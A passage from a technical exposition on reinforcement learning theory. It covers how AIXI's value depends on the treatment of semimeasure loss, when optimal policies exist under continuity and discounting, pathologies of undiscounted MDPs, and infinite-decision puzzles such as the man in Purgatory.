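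The Choquet integral is finite for every bounded return. For non-negative returns it always exists but may be infinite, just like an ordinary expectation. If the return in the example is 1 when the first bit is 1 and 0 otherwise, the integral is 1/4. It is also 1/4 for the opposite return, which is 1 when the first bit is 0 and 0 otherwise. But the two returns add up to a constant 1, whose integral is 1, so the Choquet integral of a sum can exceed the sum of the integrals. For a fixed return, the integral is still linear in the semimeasure, because $\nu$ enters the formula only through the probabilities of events. A bound shared by all the environments therefore also holds for their mixture on this reading.

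The perilous environment, where action 1 safely pays 1 and action 2 pays 2 but has an even chance of ending the run first, shows how much the readings can differ. With weight $2^{-t}$ on the $t$-th reward, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 on both readings. An agent that always chooses action 2 receives its $t$-th reward with probability $2^{-t}$, so on the death reading its value is

$$\sum_{t=1}^\infty 2^{-t} \cdot 2^{-t} \cdot 2 = 2\left(\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \tfrac1{64} + \cdots\right) = \tfrac23.$$

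Wyeth and Hutter note that the Choquet integral is larger than 2/3 here, because 0 is not a possible reward. The worst continuation of a broken-off history gives a reward of 1 at every step, so the agent is sure of a weighted total of at least 1. Each reward of 2 that arrives exceeds this minimum reward by 1. After weighting, these extra rewards add $1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + \cdots = 1/3$, so the integral is 4/3, and the risky policy now ranks above the safe one.

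| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with no reward afterwards | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, if the possible rewards are 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Ignorance, if the possible rewards are 0, 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Counting only runs that never end | 1 | 0 |

The third row differs from the second only in a reward that the environment never gives. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral agrees with the death reading if all rewards are non-negative and 0 is a possible reward. The fourth row uses a normalisation due to Solomonoff, which amounts to assuming that the next percept always arrives. The last row follows from an older definition of AIXI's value. Leike and Hutter point out that this definition assumes the agent survives forever.

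Whether the undiscounted sum is admissible can also depend on the reading. If an environment gives a reward of 1 at every step and breaks off with probability 0.1 after each reward, the expected total is 10 on the death reading. On the ignorance reading, the expected total is infinite if 1 is the only possible reward, because every continuation then gives 1 forever. If 0 is also a possible reward, the expected total is 10 again.

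With negative rewards, the two readings of semimeasure loss lead to different behavior. If every reward is $-1$ and the loss is read as a chance of death, the agent seeks death because it stops the negative rewards. The Choquet integral instead assumes that they continue, so the agent gains nothing by ending the interaction. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death, but they also say that treating it as ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst.

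## When a finite value has a best policy

Admissibility keeps the optimal value finite, at least for non-negative returns and for histories that the environment can produce, but there may be no policy that achieves it. In an environment from Wyeth and Hutter, for example, taking action 1 for the first time at step $t$ pays $1 - 1/t$. The optimal value is 1, but every policy that acts could earn more by waiting longer. Randomising doesn't help, because the expected return is then an average of numbers below 1.

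The return in this environment is below 1 on every infinite history, so it satisfies even the strongest of the four degrees of finiteness. A condition that only limits the size of the return therefore cannot guarantee a best policy.

When the optimal value is finite, there are always policies whose values are arbitrarily close to it. Here, a policy that acts at step $t$ falls short by $1/t$. But in the cash-in environment with deterministic policies, the optimal value is infinite and every policy falls infinitely short of it.

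The lack of a best policy can matter even to someone content with a return of 0.99, because an agent that always chooses the action with the highest optimal value does badly here. An action's optimal value is the least upper bound on the expected returns of policies that take that action next. If the agent is still waiting at step $t$, acting has an optimal value of $1 - 1/t$ and waiting has an optimal value of 1. The agent therefore waits at every step and gets 0, the lowest possible return.

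### Continuous returns

Policies that act later and later approach the policy of waiting for ever. Their returns approach 1, but waiting for ever gives 0. Continuity rules out such jumps. A return is continuous at an infinite history $\omega$ if for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a step $N$ such that every infinite history that agrees with $\omega$ up to step $N$ has a return within $\varepsilon$ of that of $\omega$. A return is continuous if this holds at every infinite history, which means that sufficiently late events change it very little.

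In the waiting example, the return is continuous at every infinite history on which the agent acts, because nothing after that action affects the return. It is discontinuous only at the history of endless waiting, but this single discontinuity is enough to leave the example without a best policy. However large $N$ is, another history agrees with the history of endless waiting up to step $N$ and then has the agent act, for a return of almost 1.

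With finitely many actions and percepts, a continuous return always has a best policy. Let $D_N$ be the least upper bound on the difference in return between two infinite histories that agree up to step $N$. The proof has three steps.

First, $D_N$ tends to 0. Suppose it didn't. Then for some $\varepsilon > 0$ there would be unsettled histories of every length, meaning finite histories with two continuations whose returns differ by more than $\varepsilon$. Every beginning of an unsettled history is also unsettled. Each history has only finitely many one-step extensions, so if it begins infinitely many unsettled histories, at least one of its extensions does too. Repeatedly choosing such an extension produces an infinite history whose beginnings are all unsettled. Each beginning then has a continuation whose return differs from that of the infinite history by more than $\varepsilon/2$, so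 the return is not continuous at the infinite history.

Second, if two policies agree for the first $N$ steps, they reach the same histories with the same probabilities. Their returns from any of these histories differ by at most $D_N$, so their expected returns do too.

Third, some sequence of deterministic policies has expected returns that approach the optimal value. (Deterministic policies suffice, because the expected return of a random policy is an average of theirs.) There are only finitely many rules for choosing the first action, so infinitely many policies in the sequence share one. Infinitely many of these also share a rule for the second action, and so on. Together, the shared rules form a new policy. For every $N$, it agrees for the first $N$ steps with policies whose expected returns are arbitrarily close to the optimal value, so it falls short of that value by at most $D_N$.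 Since $D_N$ tends to 0, its expected return equals the optimal value.

In the waiting example, the same construction gives the policy of waiting forever. This policy falls short by 1, and $D_N = 1$ for every $N$.

The proof also fails if there are infinitely many actions. Suppose the agent names a positive whole number $k$ once and receives $1 - 1/k$. The return depends only on the first action, so it is continuous, but no number is best.

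With a continuous return, an agent can also choose its actions one at a time. If it always takes an action with the highest optimal action value, then after $N$ steps it can still expect the original optimal value by acting well from then on. Even if it acts badly, it loses at most $D_N$. This is true for every $N$, so an agent that keeps choosing this way loses nothing.

### Which returns are continuous

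Under geometric discounting with rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the next $N$ rewards contributes at most

$$\gamma^N + \gamma^{N+1} + \gamma^{N+2} + \cdots = \frac{\gamma^N}{1-\gamma}.$$

This tends to 0 as $N$ grows, so the geometric return is continuous. With $\gamma = 0.9$, later rewards can change the return by about 3.5 after 10 steps, 0.05 after 50 and 0.0003 after 100. Any fixed summable weights also make the return continuous, because the sum of the remaining weights tends to 0. Every environment therefore has a deterministic optimal policy under such weights, as Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. They define an optimal policy as one that achieves the optimal value after every history, including histories the policy would never produce.

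Weights that depend on the history do not guarantee a best policy. In the waiting example, let the reward for the first use of action 1 have weight 1 and all other rewards weight 0. The weights then add up to at most 1 on every infinite history, so the return is admissible in every environment. But the return is still $1 - 1/t$, so there is no best policy.

The long-run average is not continuous either, even if defined with lower limits. Two histories can agree for a million steps, after which one has reward 0 forever and the other has reward 1 forever, so their averages are 0 and 1. A best policy may still exist. If each reward equals the agent's latest action, always picking 1 gives the highest possible average. But if the first use of action 1 at step $t$ fixes all later rewards at $1 - 1/t$, the average is also $1 - 1/t$, and no policy is best. Wyeth and Hutter remark that there is often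 no best policy when the goal is a tail event, an event that no finite part of the history can determine.

### Existence without discounting

The undiscounted sum is usually not continuous, and it may be infinite on some infinite histories. Whether a best policy exists then depends on the environment. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) gives a condition that covers both discounted and undiscounted rewards. Let $\sigma_t$ be the least upper bound, over all policies, of the expected weighted reward after step $t$. If there are finitely many actions and observations, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $\sigma_t$ tends to 0, then an optimal policy exists.

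Their proof has the same structure as the one above. Two policies that agree until step $t$ differ in value by at most $\sigma_t$, so the value is a continuous function of the policy. The set of policies is compact, which means every sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to a policy. A continuous function on a compact set has a maximum, so a best policy exists.

The 2011 version of the paper had a weaker assumption, which applied to each policy separately. Both the waiting example and the cash-in environment satisfy it. In the proof, Lattimore and Hutter let $t$ grow while holding two policies fixed, but continuity requires one bound for all policies that agree with a given policy until step $t$. The later version excludes the waiting example, where $\sigma_t$ is always 1 because, for every $t$, some policies wait until after $t$ and then collect almost 1.

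If an agent survives each step with probability 0.9, rewards after the next $t$ steps add at most $10 \cdot 0.9^t$ to its expected return. This bound tends to 0 as $t$ grows, so the agent has a best policy even without discounting. More generally, suppose every block of $N$ steps ends the run with probability at least $p$, whatever has happened before. Under any policy, rewards after the first $k$ blocks then add at most $(1-p)^k N/p$ to the expected return. This bound also tends to 0, so the condition that made the undiscounted sum admissible guarantees a best policy too.

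Lattimore and Hutter's condition isn't necessary for an optimal policy to exist. If the agent can claim a single reward of 1 whenever it likes, $\sigma_t$ is always 1, but any policy that eventually claims the reward is optimal.

If no reward is positive and there are finitely many actions and percepts, a best policy always exists for the undiscounted sum. To show this, we build a policy from shared rules as before. Its first $N$ rewards have the same expected total as those of a policy in the list, and later rewards can only lower the listed policy's total. The new policy's expected total after $N$ steps is therefore at least the optimal value for every $N$, and so is its expected return. (The optimal value and this return may both be $-\infty$.) The argument fails with positive rewards because a listed policy may get its return from rewards that arrive after step $N$, as in the waiting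 example.

Wyeth and Hutter extend the existence result beyond rewards. Their version of AIXI maximises the expectation of any continuous, non-negative utility function of the history. Since histories can break off in their environments, the function also assigns utilities to finite histories. Continuity then requires the utility of an infinite history's beginning to approach that of the whole history as the beginning gets longer. For example, a function that assigns 1 to every infinite history and 0 to every finite one is not continuous. They use compactness and continuity to argue that a best policy exists, as in Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, and state that some deterministic policy is also optimal if the Choquet integral replaces the expectation.

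### Jumps and ties in finite problems

The waiting example needs infinitely many states because the size of the reward depends on the step. In a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, the undiscounted sum has an optimal policy if expected gains and losses are finite. Lee and Ryu assume they are finite, but still find two pathologies that don't occur with discounting.

The example has two separate starting states. In each, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or leave for a reward of $-1$ in the first state and 1 in the second. It receives no further rewards after it leaves.

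In the first state, staying forever is optimal and has value 0. Suppose instead that the agent leaves with probability $p$ at each step. If $p$ is positive, it almost surely leaves at some point, so its value is $-1$. With $p$ at one in a million, leaving takes a million steps on average, but the value is still $-1$. Discounting removes the jump, because a loss in the distant future hardly counts. The discounted value is

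$$-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-1}(1-p)^{k-1}p = -\frac{p}{1-\gamma(1-p)},$$

which tends to 0 as $p$ does.

| Probability of leaving at each step | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ | No discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.53 | −0.92 | −1 |
| 0.01 | −0.09 | −0.50 | −1 |
| 0.001 | −0.01 | −0.09 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This matters for policy gradient methods, which improve a policy by small changes. A policy with a softmax output layer gives every action a positive probability, so its value in the first state is $-1$ no matter how long it is trained. Lee and Ryu prove that the value is continuous among policies that give every action a positive probability, and that if all rewards are non-negative, such policies can come arbitrarily close to the optimal value. In the second state, for example, any positive probability of leaving gives the full value of 1.

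The other pathology is that leaving and staying both have an optimal action value of 1 in the second state, because the agent can stay once and leave at the next step. An agent that picks any action with the highest optimal action value may therefore stay at every step and never collect the reward. Lee and Ryu conclude that methods such as Q-learning can fail to find an optimal policy even if they estimate the optimal action values well. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying once lowers the value to 0.9, so only leaving is optimal.

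In the waiting example, waiting always has the strictly higher optimal action value, so there is no tie. In both examples, the agent always keeps the chance of a high return but never uses it. With non-negative rewards, always choosing an action with the highest optimal action value gives an optimal policy if the expected optimal value still to come tends to 0 as the agent follows that policy, which discounting ensures.

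### Infinite series of decisions

Philosophers have studied the same problem without policies or discounting. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a man in Purgatory who can spend a day in Hell to earn two days in Heaven. After each day in Hell, before he has spent any time in Heaven, he receives the same offer again, without end. If a day in Heaven is worth $1$ and a day in Hell is worth $-1$, accepting $k$ deals and then stopping is worth $2k - k = k$, so one more deal always seems worthwhile. But if he accepts every deal, he stays in Hell forever.

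The total value of the deals has no finite upper bound, but the waiting example shows that the problem doesn't depend on this. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (2014) uses the term "discontinuity at infinity" for a series of choices whose values approach a number much higher than the value of the series' limit. It points out that agents in such cases are open to a money pump, a series of trades that each look attractive but together leave the agent worse off. In the waiting example, waiting one more step at step $t$ adds $1/t - 1/(t+1)$ to the reward. Suppose that from step 2 on, the agent must pay half of this gain each time it waits. Each payment seems worthwhile, but an agent that always pays loses 1/4 in total and never receives the reward.

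One could object that the individual choices are not sensible after all. A deal is worth accepting only if the man will refuse a later one. If he knows he will accept them all, he should refuse now. But if he knows he will refuse the next deal, he should accept this one, and the same reasoning will apply to the next.

To study agents that foresee their own later choices, Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own action. They prove that an equilibrium exists when $\sigma_t$ tends to 0. The undiscounted waiting example has no equilibrium. Suppose it had one, and let $V_t$ be its value when the agent is still waiting at step $t$. The player at step $t$ could wait, so $V_t \ge V_{t+1}$, or act, so $V_t \ge 1 - 1/t$. Then $V_t \ge 1 - 1/s$ for every later step $s$, so $V_t \ge 1$, which is impossible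 because no policy reaches a value of 1.

Arntzenius and colleagues reject two ways of dealing with such puzzles. They consider it ad hoc to exclude infinite cases from decision theory, for example by requiring bounded utilities. They also reject calling the whole series of choices irrational when each choice is rational. They object that people make decisions one at a time, so a rule about whole series would give nobody a reason to change any single choice. This objection is weaker for an agent's designer, who can choose the whole policy in advance.

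They argue that the ability to bind oneself helps. A man who can commit in advance to exactly 1,000 deals ends up 1,000 days ahead. Any finite number of deals is better than accepting them all, though no number is best, since one more deal would always be better. The optimal value of a history already comes from comparing whole policies, as if the agent could bind itself to one. An agent that reconsiders at every step may get far less.

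Binding helps the man in Purgatory even though his preferences never change. It is more familiar as a remedy for changing preferences, as in an example of Lattimore and Hutter's. An agent can take a reward of 4 now, or take 1 now and then choose between 3 at the second step and 1 at the second step followed by 3 at the third. Its present weights for the three steps are 2, 1 and 2, so the options are worth 8, 5 and 9. At the second step, however, its weights for the two remaining steps will be 3 and 1, and it will prefer the immediate 3. If it can't bind itself, it should therefore take the 4, for a value of 8. Binding itself to the last option would raise this to 9.

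Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that whether someone makes infinitely many decisions one by one or all at once can be "the difference between riches and ruin". In another of their puzzles, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and offers infinitely many bets on when that will happen. The first bet pays 3 if tails comes on toss 1 and loses 1 if it never comes. The second loses 4 on toss 1 and pays 9 on toss 2, the third loses 10 on toss 2 and pays 21 on toss 3, and so on. The expected gains are 1.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, so each bet is worth taking by itself. But whenever tails comes, one bet pays and the next loses 1 more than that, so taking all the bets loses 1 for certain. Someone who had to take all the bets or none would take none. Someone who commits to the first ten has an expected gain of about 1.999, but this comes from a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning 3,069, and by far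 the most likely result is still a loss of 1.
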